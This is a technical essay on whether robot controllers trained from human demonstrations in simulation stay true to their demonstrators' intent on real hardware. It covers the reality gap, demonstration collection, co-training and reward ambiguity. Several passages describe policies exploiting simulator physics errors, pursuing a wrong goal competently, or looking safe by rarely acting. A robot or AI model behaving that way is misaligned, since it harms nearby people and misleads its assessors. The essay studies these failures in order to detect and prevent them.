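# Whether behavior learned from human demonstrations in simulation stays aligned on real robots

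## What is learned, what changes on hardware, and what counts as aligned

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs a task, often by steering the robot or a simulated copy of it, software records what happens, and a learning algorithm fits a controller to the recording. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to write down as rules, such as driving or tying a knot. Much of the demonstration now takes place in simulators, because crashes there damage no hardware and a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once. The finished controller then runs on a real machine, whose cameras, motors and surroundings differ from the simulated ones.

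Robotics has a large literature on whether a controller learned from human demonstrations in simulation still works on a real robot. Whether it still does what the demonstrators meant is a separate question, because a controller can work well on the robot and still be badly out of line with their intent.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A *policy* is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into actions. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that Carnegie Mellon University researchers built in the late 1980s to drive a vehicle. It had one hidden layer of five units and turned camera images into driving commands. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), ALVINN drove across North America. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task, with the observation and action at each step,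 such as the log of an expert pilot's stunts with a model helicopter.

There are two main ways to get a policy from demonstrations. *Behavior cloning* trains the policy by supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, which is how ALVINN learned to steer. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, a numerical score for behavior, that would explain the demonstrations, and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. In 2011, Zucker and colleagues used this method on a four-legged robot, inferring a penalty for stepping on different kinds of terrain from an expert's demonstrations. A planner could then use that penalty to choose footsteps on new ground. Their terrain penalty is a *learned reward*, which is any function that engineers fit to human data and then use to train or judge a policy.

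According to Osa and colleagues, a cloned policy is valid as long as its mapping from states to actions is valid, and a policy from inverse reinforcement learning is valid as long as the estimated reward represents the desired behavior. Both conditions can fail before any hardware is involved, because a cloned policy's small errors compound as it drifts from the recorded states, and many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Moving to a real robot makes both conditions harder to meet.

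*Zero-shot transfer* means running a simulator-trained policy on hardware with no further training. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites the example of GraspVLA, a model that grasped real objects after pretraining on a billion frames of simulated grasping. Zero-shot transfer is now routine for walking robots, according to the monograph. Robot arms usually need some real data as well, because contact, deformation and vision differ from their simulated versions.

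### Three parts of the reality gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy π:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. A large reality gap can go with a small performance gap if the policy is robust to the differences. J reflects only what the reward measures, and this limitation matters later on.

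Surveys divide the reality gap in various ways, but three parts are enough for a question about both aims and skill: sensor data, dynamics and situations.

Sensor data differs because simulators idealize sensors. Many render images through a perfect pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, color fringing and the skew that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects. Simulated noise is often Gaussian with a fixed variance, whereas real noise depends on temperature, motion, lighting and the surface in view. Real depth sensors return no data from some shiny surfaces. Real measurements also arrive late. According to *Physical AI*, the typical symptom is a correct plan carried out at the wrong place or time.

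Dynamics covers how the machine and the world respond to a command. Friction and mass are hard to measure and change with wear. Simulated motors usually deliver torque instantly, but real motors lag, and their maximum torque drops when the battery voltage sags. Wind and turbulence are too chaotic for any simulator to reproduce exactly. A policy trained on the wrong values will overshoot, slip or stall. Training can also produce policies that score well in simulation only because they exploit an error in the simulator's physics.

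Situations include what people and objects do, as well as any objects and layouts that the training scenes left out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans are typically simplified agents with preset motion patterns and a few basic reactions to the robot, and that a policy may learn to rely on those wrong assumptions. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, for example, a policy can do very well without ever making room for them.

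Differences in sensor data, situations or dynamics can each break a policy. They can also upset a learned reward, which is a function of inputs too, though in different proportions. Sensor data is the most direct threat. If a reward scores camera images, glare or a new lens can change a run's score when the behavior is the same, and can even put a bad run above a good one. Such a change in ranking under a fixed reward function is called *reward drift*. Unfamiliar situations are the next most direct threat. A reward fitted to encounters with lone walkers will return some number for a child on a scooter, but nothing in the human data supports that number. Dynamics matter less directly. Slippery pavement does not change how much room people want, but it can produce motions unlike any in the data behind the reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) explains that a reward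 specified in simulation can miss the real objective because the task model is incomplete, or because mismatches in observations, actions and dynamics cascade into the reward. Simulated rewards also often use privileged data, such as exact collisions, that a real robot cannot measure.

A broken reward changes how a robot behaves on hardware only if the robot uses the reward there to plan or keep learning. A policy frozen after training in simulation no longer uses the reward, but an assessor who grades its real runs with that reward can still misjudge them.

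### A definition that can be tested

Paul Christiano's essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". A robot can try and fail, so a fumbled grasp is not evidence of misalignment under this definition. The definition is difficult for an engineer to apply because it is not clear how to determine what a network that turns pixels into wheel speeds is trying to do, at least in a way that could be defended in a test report.

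Under a testable definition, a policy is aligned if its behavior on hardware still serves what the demonstrators intended, including constraints they followed but didn't state. This definition is less precise about motives than Christiano's, but two people watching the same run can agree on whether the policy passed.

The unstated constraints are the hard part because demonstrations record both habits that the demonstrators would insist on and habits they never noticed, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Osa and colleagues describe a person who steers around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot then learns to make the same detour where there is no obstacle. Someone therefore has to decide, preferably before training, which regularities in the demonstrations were intended, and define a measurement and a limit for each.

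Take a sidewalk delivery robot. Suppose that people steer a simulated one to several hundred front doors, and that all of them, without any instruction to do so, stay at least 1.2 meters away from pedestrians. The written task says only to get the parcel to the door. On a real sidewalk the trained policy can then do one of three things:

- It reaches the door and still keeps its distance from people. This is the aligned outcome.
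- It gets stuck at a curb, or it collides with something. This is a *skill failure*, an attempt at the intended task that fails.
- It drives smoothly to the door and passes people at 30 centimeters on the way. This is a *wrong-aim failure*, competent behavior directed at something the demonstrators did not intend.

The distinction between the last two comes from work on simulated games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separate systems that fail to do anything sensible in a new environment from those that keep their capabilities but pursue the wrong goal. They regard the second kind as potentially more dangerous, because a capable system can accomplish a lot in pursuit of the wrong goal. Similarly, people notice and repair a delivery robot that gets stuck, but one that brushes past people can go on doing so for months.

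The delivery robot could go wrong in this way if the simulated pedestrians always walked on the building side of the sidewalk. Demonstrators avoiding them would have driven along the curb, so "follow the curb" would fit the recordings as well as "keep away from people" does. On a street where people walk along the curb, following it would bring the robot close to them. The robot could also take the same path because low sun blinded the camera and the policy had no sign of a pedestrian to avoid. These two causes need quite different repairs, so "wrong-aim" is best treated as a first description of what happened until further experiments have isolated the cause.

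The 1.2-meter limit is also open to argument. It is the outer edge of "personal" space in anthropologist Edward Hall's scheme, which puts intimate space below 0.45 meters and social space between 1.2 and 3.6 meters. *Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) points out that comfortable distance varies with location and culture. People also care about more than clearance. *Look Further* (2026), which includes a 42-participant study of a delivery robot in residential hallways, reports that the distance at which a robot *reacts* to a person strongly affects the encounter. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists eight principles, including comfort, legibility and politeness. A developer can avoid part of the dispute by taking the limit from the demonstrations, for instance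 the clearance that demonstrators kept in 95 percent of encounters. That limit would reflect what the demonstrators did, though people may judge distances differently on a screen than on a street.

### Why one success rate cannot separate the outcomes

If success means that the parcel arrived, then the aligned robot and the one that brushes past people get the same mark. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, writes the problem as an identity:

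success rate = safe success rate + unsafe success rate

Suppose the delivery robot completes 90 of 100 trips both in simulation and on the street. It keeps its distance on 88 of the successful trips in simulation, but on only 30 of those on the street. With a reward that counts only arrivals, the performance gap is zero, even though the safe success rate has fallen from 88 percent to 30 percent.

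Those numbers are invented, but an experiment with real people produced similar ones. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran a wheeled robot 320 times through staged encounters with volunteers, using eight controllers and counting a run as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision. In one scenario, the robot crossed a room with three people in it. Four controllers succeeded in all five of their runs there, yet their average closest distance to a person ranged from 0.23 meters, well inside intimate space, to 0.69 meters. Five runs per controller is a small sample, although the difference between the two extremes was statistically significant. The controllers were hand-designed, so the result doesn't show how often learned policies lose their clearance, but it does show that controllers with perfect success rates can keep very different distances from people.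 Distance is an incomplete measure too, since the volunteers gave their best ratings in that room to a controller that averaged 0.53 meters, not the one that averaged 0.69.

A success rate also counts all failures the same, though few people would consider a timeout as bad as a collision with a person. Of the 42 unsuccessful runs in the whole experiment, 24 were timeouts and 7 were collisions with a person.

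Robot arms show the same pattern. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated tabletop policies for excessive force, disturbed objects and similar violations, and found them in 18 to 28 percent of episodes even for the fifteen policies with success rates above 90 percent. It also tested a real arm, using a policy trained on 200 human demonstrations on that same arm. The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, but in 4 of those 26 the object slipped or dropped before its intended release and still ended up in the box. Those four look like lapses of skill, so a count of "unsafe successes" can include clumsy attempts at the right task as well as competent attempts at the wrong one, without distinguishing between them. Success rates can also hide smaller differences. In *RoboEval* (2025), two policies packed a box with overlapping success rates of about one half, but one moved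 its hand along a path 2.7 times as long as the other's.

Replacing the success rate with a violation rate does not help much because, as *SafeStage* warns, a policy can look safe by rarely acting. For example, a delivery robot that never leaves the depot never gets too close to anyone. An assessor needs at least a count of each outcome, supported by a record of what the policy commanded, what the robot did and where the people were. *Physical AI* similarly argues that a yes-or-no success flag cannot distinguish a delayed command, which calls for recalibration, from a correctly executed action that is wrong for the task, which calls for new supervision.

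### The decisions, in order

Aljalbout and colleagues offer a six-step recipe that begins with designing the simulation and ends with adjusting it after real trials. Where the aim matters, the developer must write down what the demonstrators mean before designing the simulation, including unstated constraints, with a measurement and a limit for each. The developer then decides how to collect demonstrations, whether to add real ones, whether to copy actions or infer a reward, and what to calibrate or vary in the simulator. If there is a learned reward, the developer next decides how to check its rankings on real sensor data. The developer then chooses tests that will distinguish lost skill from a changed aim, the number of real trials, and the stages and limits under which the robot first meets the public. Finally, the assessor decides how far the safety case, the structured argument that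 the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, can rely on simulation results.

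## Collecting human demonstrations in a simulator and adding real ones

Once the intended constraints are written down, people can start demonstrating the task. The number of demonstrations they record varies widely. Researchers collected about 80,000 in Habitat, a simulator of home interiors, to train policies for ground robots, while a robot-arm project in late 2026 used one per task and generated the rest with software. In both cases, a recording contains only what the controls let the person do, and the policy can learn from it only through what the robot's own sensors would have detected.

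### Controls, cameras and timing

A keyboard or gamepad is cheap, and people can use one from home, but a key is either up or down. If it commands one fixed speed, a demonstrator can't record slowing down beside a child. A SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that the operator pushes and twists in six directions, gives graded commands. In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one to steer a real kitchen arm, and used motion-capture gloves for a humanoid with fingers. A leader arm is a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand while the robot's joints follow. A virtual-reality headset adds depth and lets the demonstrator look around, but the data may then include reactions to things the robot's camera never shows.

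The simulated cameras therefore need to sit roughly where the real ones do. When Maddukuri and colleagues trained on the simulator's default view instead of an aligned one, success fell from 67 to 56 percent on moving objects from a counter to a sink, and from 95 to 70 percent on moving a cup with the humanoid. Their aligned view was only approximate and left out the real camera's fisheye distortion. They also re-rendered an existing dataset from new viewpoints, which is easy in a simulator. The new viewpoints hid the drawers and stove knobs, so they dropped the tasks that used them and kept 60,000 of 72,000 demonstrations. If a viewpoint hides a puddle that the demonstrator swerved around, the omission is much harder to notice than a missing drawer, and it produces the same unexplained detours that Osa and colleagues describe.

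The same policy can behave differently on a real robot if its actions run at a different rate. If each recorded action moves the hand one centimeter, a simulator that takes ten actions a second moves it at 10 centimeters per second, while a real controller that takes twenty moves it at 20. The simulated arm must also respond to each command as the real arm does. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, recorded one trajectory on a real arm, replayed the same commands in the simulator, and adjusted the simulated joints' stiffness and damping until the two hand paths stayed within about 2 centimeters of each other.

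Developers then filter the recordings, usually by keeping those that completed the task. This removes recoveries along with failures. In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) discarded failed attempts and note that their real demonstrations therefore contain few examples of someone missing an object and trying again. A success filter also keeps every trip on which a demonstrator reached the door by squeezing past somebody. Shi and colleagues also cut long stretches of free movement between the key stages, which gave smoother motion. This is sensible for tabletop tasks, but it can also remove the moments when a person waits or takes a longer route.

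### What people do differently when nothing can break

A demonstrator in a simulator risks nothing, has a narrower field of view and often feels no motion. Driving researchers have studied the effects of these differences because they use simulators to test drugs, road signs and older drivers. *Beyond Basics* sets out the two standards they use. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the numbers match those from the road. It has relative validity if a change such as drinking alcohol shifts the measure in the same way in both places, even if the numbers differ.

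Some measures of driving match well between a simulator and the road, but others differ. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, drivers on a placebo varied their lane position by 20.27 centimeters in the simulator and 19.58 on the road, a difference that was not significant. When following a car that kept changing speed, the same drivers took 2.29 seconds to react in the simulator and 2.75 on the road. Their gain, the size of their own speed changes relative to the lead car's, was 1.01 in the simulator and 1.22 on the road. Across all doses, both of these car-following differences were significant.

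Choice of speed can differ much more between simulator and road. *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings* cites an earlier check of a Beijing simulator in which people drove about 24 kilometers per hour faster than drivers on the real road, although the two sets of speeds were almost perfectly correlated (0.990). The extra speed may come from the absence of danger or from a weak sense of motion, and these figures can't distinguish between the two. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, speed control in simple driving was the same in both settings, but steering angles averaged 1.5 degrees larger in the simulator. *EEG-Based Neurocognitive Metrics May Predict Simulated and On-Road Driving Performance* compared 47 older drivers' results in the simulator and on the road. Of those who were safe on the road, 72.7 percent did well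 in the simulator, and of those who were unsafe, 71.4 percent did badly, so the two results disagreed for more than a quarter of each group.

*Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* concludes that the evidence points to limited absolute validity, but adds that it may not be needed for every purpose. Relative validity can be enough for choosing between two road signs, but behavior cloning needs absolute validity because it copies the demonstrators' actual values, such as their speed. If they drive too fast in the simulator, the policy learns to drive too fast, even if they slow down in the right places.

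None of these figures transfers directly to a person steering a delivery robot from a knee-high camera. Delay also distorts demonstrations. Someone landing a drone in the AirSim flight simulator, or steering anything else whose picture arrives late, will tend to move a little, then wait and look, and these pauses end up in the data. The developer has to measure the bias for the specific task by having some of the same people handle a few dozen of the same encounters with the real robot. If they leave 0.8 meters of clearance in the simulator and 1.2 meters in a real corridor, the real distance is better evidence of what they want.

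### Turning one demonstration into thousands

Human time is expensive, so most projects now multiply what they record. The standard tool is MimicGen, a 2023 program that cuts a demonstration into segments, each tied to one object, such as reaching for a mug and then carrying it to a shelf. For a new scene it moves each segment along with its object:

H_new(t) = O_new · O_old⁻¹ · H_old(t)

H is the pose (position and orientation) of the robot's hand at time t, and O is the pose of the object. If the mug is 10 centimeters further left and turned by 30 degrees, the hand's path shifts and turns with it. The program joins the transformed segments, runs the result in the simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds. Maddukuri and colleagues used this method to turn 100 human demonstrations per kitchen task into 10,000, and 10 per humanoid task into 1,000.

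The formula assumes that a motion's purpose depends only on its relation to one object. Suppose the demonstrator swung wide on the way to the mug because a full wine glass stood nearby. When the mug moves, the detour moves with it, but the glass stays where it was. The copied path then goes around empty space and may pass straight over the glass the person was avoiding. A success check that tests only whether the mug reached the shelf will accept this path unless something falls over.

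*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) generates new versions of the scene as well. Its software builds a *digital twin*, a close replica of the scene, from one video of a tabletop. It separates the objects, makes a 3D model of each, uses a vision-language model to estimate mass and friction, and settles everything in a physics engine. It then generates *digital cousins*, which change the objects, the layout or the task but keep the ways a robot can use things, so a mug with a new shape still has a handle to hold. Policies trained only on this data placed a real pot on a stove in up to 99 percent of trials, and training with varied objects raised success by 50 percentage points on pots from outside the reconstructed scene. For the new tasks, a model proposes what to do with the objects on the table, and software turns the proposal into a goal test. Because no person chose those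 tasks, we can't use a demonstrator's intention to judge whether the robot did them properly.

The project with one demonstration per task is *SimScale*. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SimScale*, had AI agents write programs that generate many plausible shapes of mug, pot or charger, and then adapt the single demonstration to each. An agent first reduces the demonstration to a storyboard of key moments. When the person hung a mug on a rack, they moved the left arm's wrist camera close to the rack to look at it before hanging the mug with the right arm. The look touches nothing, so a program that divided the recording wherever a gripper opened or closed would have lost it. Other agents then write and test motions for each new object, and keep only those that finish the task at the human's pace, reaching each key moment within 2 seconds of the person's time. MimicGen's two-armed successor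 varies the starting positions. With 10 objects and 1,000 trajectories per task, the average score on the real robot was 57.6 percent. With 160 objects and 16,000 trajectories it passed 96 percent on all three tasks. (The score gives partial credit, for example half for handing the mug over.)

Dai and colleagues also gave the same human demonstration to GPT-6-Astra and had it write a program for each object. Those programs solved the tasks in simulation more than 95 percent of the time, but policies trained on their motions almost entirely failed on the real robot. The motions contained odd pauses and uneven speeds, and the arm often approached an object while the wrist camera couldn't see it. This is good evidence that a human's way of doing a task contains useful information beyond the end result. It is weaker evidence that the pipeline preserves intent, because looking at the rack also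 helped the robot succeed. A pause made out of courtesy doesn't raise the task score, and it survives only if an agent recognizes it as a key moment. Also, 16,000 adaptations of one recording count as only one observation of what people want.

### An accurate world or human-like motion

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether software-generated motions need to resemble human ones, using a robot arm and a dexterous hand that picked objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by color. They varied world grounding and behavior grounding independently. *World grounding* means fitting the simulator's cameras, layout and motor response to measurements of the real system. *Behavior grounding* means producing the simulated motions by adapting human demonstrations with MimicGen. The version without behavior grounding used a grasp generator and a motion planner instead. Even without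 world grounding, the simulator was fairly close to the real system, with its head camera about 3 centimeters out of place and its belt 14 millimeters too low.

All five policies trained on the same 100 real demonstrations, and four of them also trained on about 1,500 simulated trajectories. Each policy then made 50 attempts on the real robot, 24 under familiar conditions and 26 with red lighting, a faster belt, new objects, or all three together.

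| Simulated data added | Familiar (of 24) | Changed (of 26) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 52% |
| Neither grounded | 18 | 11 | 58% |
| Behavior grounded only | 20 | 14 | 68% |
| World grounded only | 21 | 17 | 76% |
| Both grounded | 23 | 20 | 86% |

World grounding added 18 percentage points and behavior grounding added 10, each averaged over the other factor. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and Liu and colleagues treat the differences as trends.

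The researchers had expected human-like motion to matter mainly when the simulated world is inaccurate, but in the table, behavior grounding added 10 points in both worlds. They suspected that their calibrated world was still not accurate enough, so they made its images more realistic with a video-translation method and trained again on 25 real and 75 simulated trajectories. Policies trained on human-derived motion and on planner-made motion then each succeeded in 17 of 24 attempts. This tie fits their hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because behavior grounding had added only two successes in the 24 familiar attempts of the main experiment, and 17 out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent.

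Success here means that the object landed in the right bin, so the finding is about the robot's skill, not whether it has the right aim. If a delivery robot's planner produces simulated paths that pass too close to pedestrians, a more accurate simulator will help the robot pass too close to real ones. Human-like motion can still matter for unstated constraints, such as keeping a safe distance from people, even when it no longer affects success.

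These policies combined their sources in a way that makes this a practical concern. In one run, the robot approached an object as the human demonstrators did, missed, and then accelerated backward along the belt to catch it. That fast, direct movement is typical of the planner, and it would need closer review if a worker's hands were nearby. Liu and colleagues think the policies imitate real demonstrations in the situations those cover and fall back on simulated behavior elsewhere, though they chose the runs by hand and offer them as illustrations. If they are right, the simulated data determines what the robot does wherever real demonstrations are missing.

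### How much real data, and in what mix

Training on simulated and real demonstrations together is called *co-training*. Maddukuri and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two imitation errors:

L = α · L_sim + (1 − α) · L_real

The weight α is the chance that a training example comes from simulation. Across six tasks on an arm and a humanoid, average success was 45.3 percent with real demonstrations alone, 76.8 percent after adding a large general simulation dataset, 81.1 percent after adding simulated versions of the target tasks instead, and 83.2 percent with all three datasets. A good deal of the gain comes from closing a cabinet door, which went from 10 to 100 percent. Without that task, the average still rises substantially, from 52.4 percent with real demonstrations alone to 79.8 percent with all three. All the results use the best of three training checkpoints for each policy, which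 inflates them somewhat.

When Ranawaka and colleagues added real demonstrations to simulated ones, success at storing a marker similarly rose from 60 to 92 percent. Liu and colleagues found that a large pretrained model succeeded in 45 of 50 trials with 100 real demonstrations plus fully grounded simulation, compared with 41 of 50 with 1,000 real demonstrations alone.

The best mixing ratio appears to depend on the task and on what each data source lacks. On the humanoid's cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, Maddukuri and colleagues got their best result with a 99 percent simulation share, and success fell from 95 to 60 percent as they raised that share toward 99.9 percent. In *MobRT*, Mei, Qiu and colleagues (2025) sampled equally often from 20 real demonstrations and 300 planner-made ones. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 ablation, more simulation could hurt on a pick-and-place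 task that the policy already did well from real data, while a harder drawer task needed an intermediate share. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got the best results near 50 percent simulation, but they mixed it with recordings of human hands and added 80 real-robot episodes per task afterwards.

These researchers all chose the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations by success rate. At 99 percent simulation, a habit that appears only in the real demonstrations, such as stopping for people, carries 1 percent of the training weight. A developer who cares about that habit should measure it at every ratio tried, and may prefer a mix with a slightly lower success rate.

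Shi and colleagues go beyond imitation. They first co-train a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into robot actions, and then let it practice in simulation by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error toward a reward. Throughout the practice they keep a term that penalizes departures from the real demonstrations:

L = L_RL + β · L_real

Across four tabletop tasks, a model called OpenVLA had an average success rate on real robots of 9.1 percent with real data only, 40.0 percent after ordinary co-training and 64.0 percent after the practice stage. For another model, π0.5, the figures were 26.7, 45.9 and 66.1 percent. Removing the real data from both stages lowered π0.5's success on pick-and-place from 81.3 percent with the full method to 6.3 percent.

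This method carries an extra alignment risk because the robot is now trained to maximize a reward that engineers wrote. In the version for π0.5, the pick-and-place reward gives 0.2 for a grasp and 1 for a placement, and deducts 0.4 if the object later leaves the container. It has no term for how the arm moves. The β term pulls the policy back toward human behavior, but only in situations like those in the 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Some evidence about alignment is also lost because the scoring doesn't separate wrong-aim failures from skill failures. In the task of pushing a cube of a named color, for example, pushing the wrong cube counts the same as failing to touch the right one.

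### Checking a demonstration set before training

The checks below need no trained policy, and most take hours rather than weeks.

1. Measure every written constraint on the original human recordings, separately for each person, before any multiplication. Count the recordings that put the constraint to the test. Three hundred trips along empty sidewalks contain no information about clearance.
2. Compare those measurements with a small set from the same people and the real machine. Where the two disagree, collect more real demonstrations or correct the limit.
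3. Replay a sample of recorded commands in the simulator from their saved starting states, and then slowly on the robot with nobody nearby. Large differences in path or speed point to the controller or the control rate.
4. Watch some recordings through the robot's cameras alone. If a viewer can't tell why the demonstrator turned or stopped, the policy probably can't either.
5. Look for accidental rules that fit the recordings as well as the intended one does, such as following the curb. Record new situations in which the two rules call for different actions.
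6. Repeat the constraint measurements on the multiplied data, and inspect a sample of what the filters rejected. A constraint that held in 95 percent of human recordings and holds in 60 percent of generated ones did not survive the copying.
7. Label each trajectory with its origin (which person, which source recording, or a planner), and keep all descendants of one recording on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the policy remembers that recording.

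## Choosing between copying actions and inferring a reward

Once the demonstrations pass these checks, the developer must choose between copying the recorded actions and inferring a reward from them. Suppose the real robot's brakes are weaker than the simulated ones. A policy that copies actions will still brake where the demonstrators braked. Given an inferred reward, a planner that models the weaker brakes can search for the action that now scores best, which may be to brake earlier. This is the usual argument for inferring a reward, but it assumes the reward is right about outcomes the simulator rarely or never produced.

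### How copying errors grow

A cloned policy can drift away from the demonstrations even if the dynamics stay the same. Let e be the probability, at each step, that it picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the states that demonstrators visited. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere no demonstration covers, and every later action is wrong too. The chance that the robot has made its first mistake by step t is at most te. Adding this up over a run of T steps bounds the expected number of mistakes:

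e + 2e + … + Te = eT(T + 1)/2 ≤ eT²

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as eT² and point out that the extra cost really does grow quadratically in some problems. Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
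3. Have the demonstrator label each of those states with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labels to the data, retrain and repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation.

The error e now refers to states that the policy itself reaches, so it still applies after the robot makes a mistake. If a wrong action adds at most u to the cost of a run when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the expected extra cost is at most about ueT.

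With e = 0.0001, T = 100 and u = 1, eT² is 1 and eT is 0.01, so cloning averages one mistake per run and DAgger averages one per hundred runs. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its policy has to be right in a wider range of states, which may make its e higher. But its e would have to rise a hundredfold, to 0.01, before the advantage disappeared.

u can matter more. A delivery robot that drifts toward the edge of the sidewalk can steer back, so u is small. If it drops off the curb and can't climb back up, that one mistake ruins the rest of the run, so u is close to T and the bound is again about eT².

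A simulator is a good place to run DAgger because the early policies' mistakes harm nobody. However, the person labels only states that the robot reaches under simulated dynamics, and bases those labels on experience with simulated brakes. Someone who has seen late braking work every time in the simulator will keep labeling it as correct.

Plain cloning can also avoid quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that growth is linear without extra labeling when cloning uses the log loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and that a single policy, used at every time step, can represent this behavior. Without further assumptions, DAgger-style labeling can't improve on this linear growth. People are less consistent,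 and when a demonstrator's actions vary, growth is again quadratic in the worst case.

These bounds also treat an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different. That makes sense for a choice between stopping and going, but a policy that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so e is close to 1 and the bounds are useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out. Their proof uses two systems that can't be distinguished using the demonstrations, each of which becomes unstable under the other's expert policy. A smooth policy that imitates the demonstrations closely will destabilize one of them. In their simulated example, sending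 no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. Simchowitz and colleagues find that the error grows much less if the policy commits to several actions at a time (chunking) or if it is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of states also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and deliberately varied data. Chunking has a drawback near people, though, because a robot that takes ten actions a second in chunks of eight drives for 0.8 seconds without responding to anything new.

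The exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, and found that the cloned policy did no worse relative to the expert on longer runs. A developer can check how a cloned policy's error grows by plotting it against run length in the simulator.

### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Inferring a reward has a different weakness, which is that demonstrations don't determine a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Most methods rule it out by assuming that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but many other rewards still fit the demonstrations.

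One family comes from *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add its change to the reward at every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later rewards. For example, if Φ measures closeness to the door, a delivery robot gains points by approaching the door and loses them by backing away. Over any run, the shaping terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy doesn't change and an observer can't tell from demonstrations whether the shaping is there.

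The shaping is harmless as long as the dynamics stay the same. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains why it can cause harm when they change. If the software stores one reward number per state and action, each number depends on the next state s′ that the simulator produced. On hardware the same action leads to a different state, so the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the best policy under the stored reward may be a bad one.

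Suppose that a delivery robot has to stop at a line before a crossing. Demonstrators brake late because in the simulator this always stops the robot in time. Late braking is worth 1, and early braking is worth 0.8 because it wastes a few seconds. Suppose too that the learner recovers these two numbers exactly, as a reward over states and actions. On hardware, late braking overshoots the line 30 percent of the time, and an overshoot costs 10. The true value of late braking is now

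0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.7 − 3 = −2.3

Early braking still stops the robot and is still worth 0.8. But the learned reward still gives 1 for late braking and 0.8 for early braking, so a planner that maximizes it brakes late. Adding the weak brakes to the planner's model doesn't help, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot stops. A cloned policy would make the same mistake. On video, both would look like a robot with poor brakes, although the planner is correctly maximizing its learned reward.

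### How bad the ambiguity can get

It may seem that the learner could avoid this by letting the reward depend on the outcome as well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that this leaves even more freedom. Take the true reward R₁, and pick any numbers L(s, a) at all. Then there is another reward R₂ such that:

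- in the simulator, R₂ has the same average as R₁ for every state and action;
- on hardware, R₂ averages exactly L(s, a) for every state and action whose outcomes have different probabilities there.

Demonstrations depend on the reward only through its averages in the simulator, so they can't distinguish two rewards, R₁ and R₂, that have the same averages there. But where the real robot's dynamics differ from the simulator's, R₂ can favor any behavior.

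The proof uses only two equations for each state and action, one for the average reward in the simulator and one for the average on hardware. If the outcome probabilities differ, some set of rewards for the outcomes satisfies both. For example, if the simulated robot overshoots 10 percent of the time after braking late, the true rewards of 1 for stopping and −10 for overshooting average −0.1. Rewards of −1 for stopping and 8 for overshooting have the same average, so they fit the demonstrations equally well. If the real robot overshoots 30 percent of the time, this second set averages 1.7, and a planner using it would choose late braking over early braking because late braking produces more overshoots.

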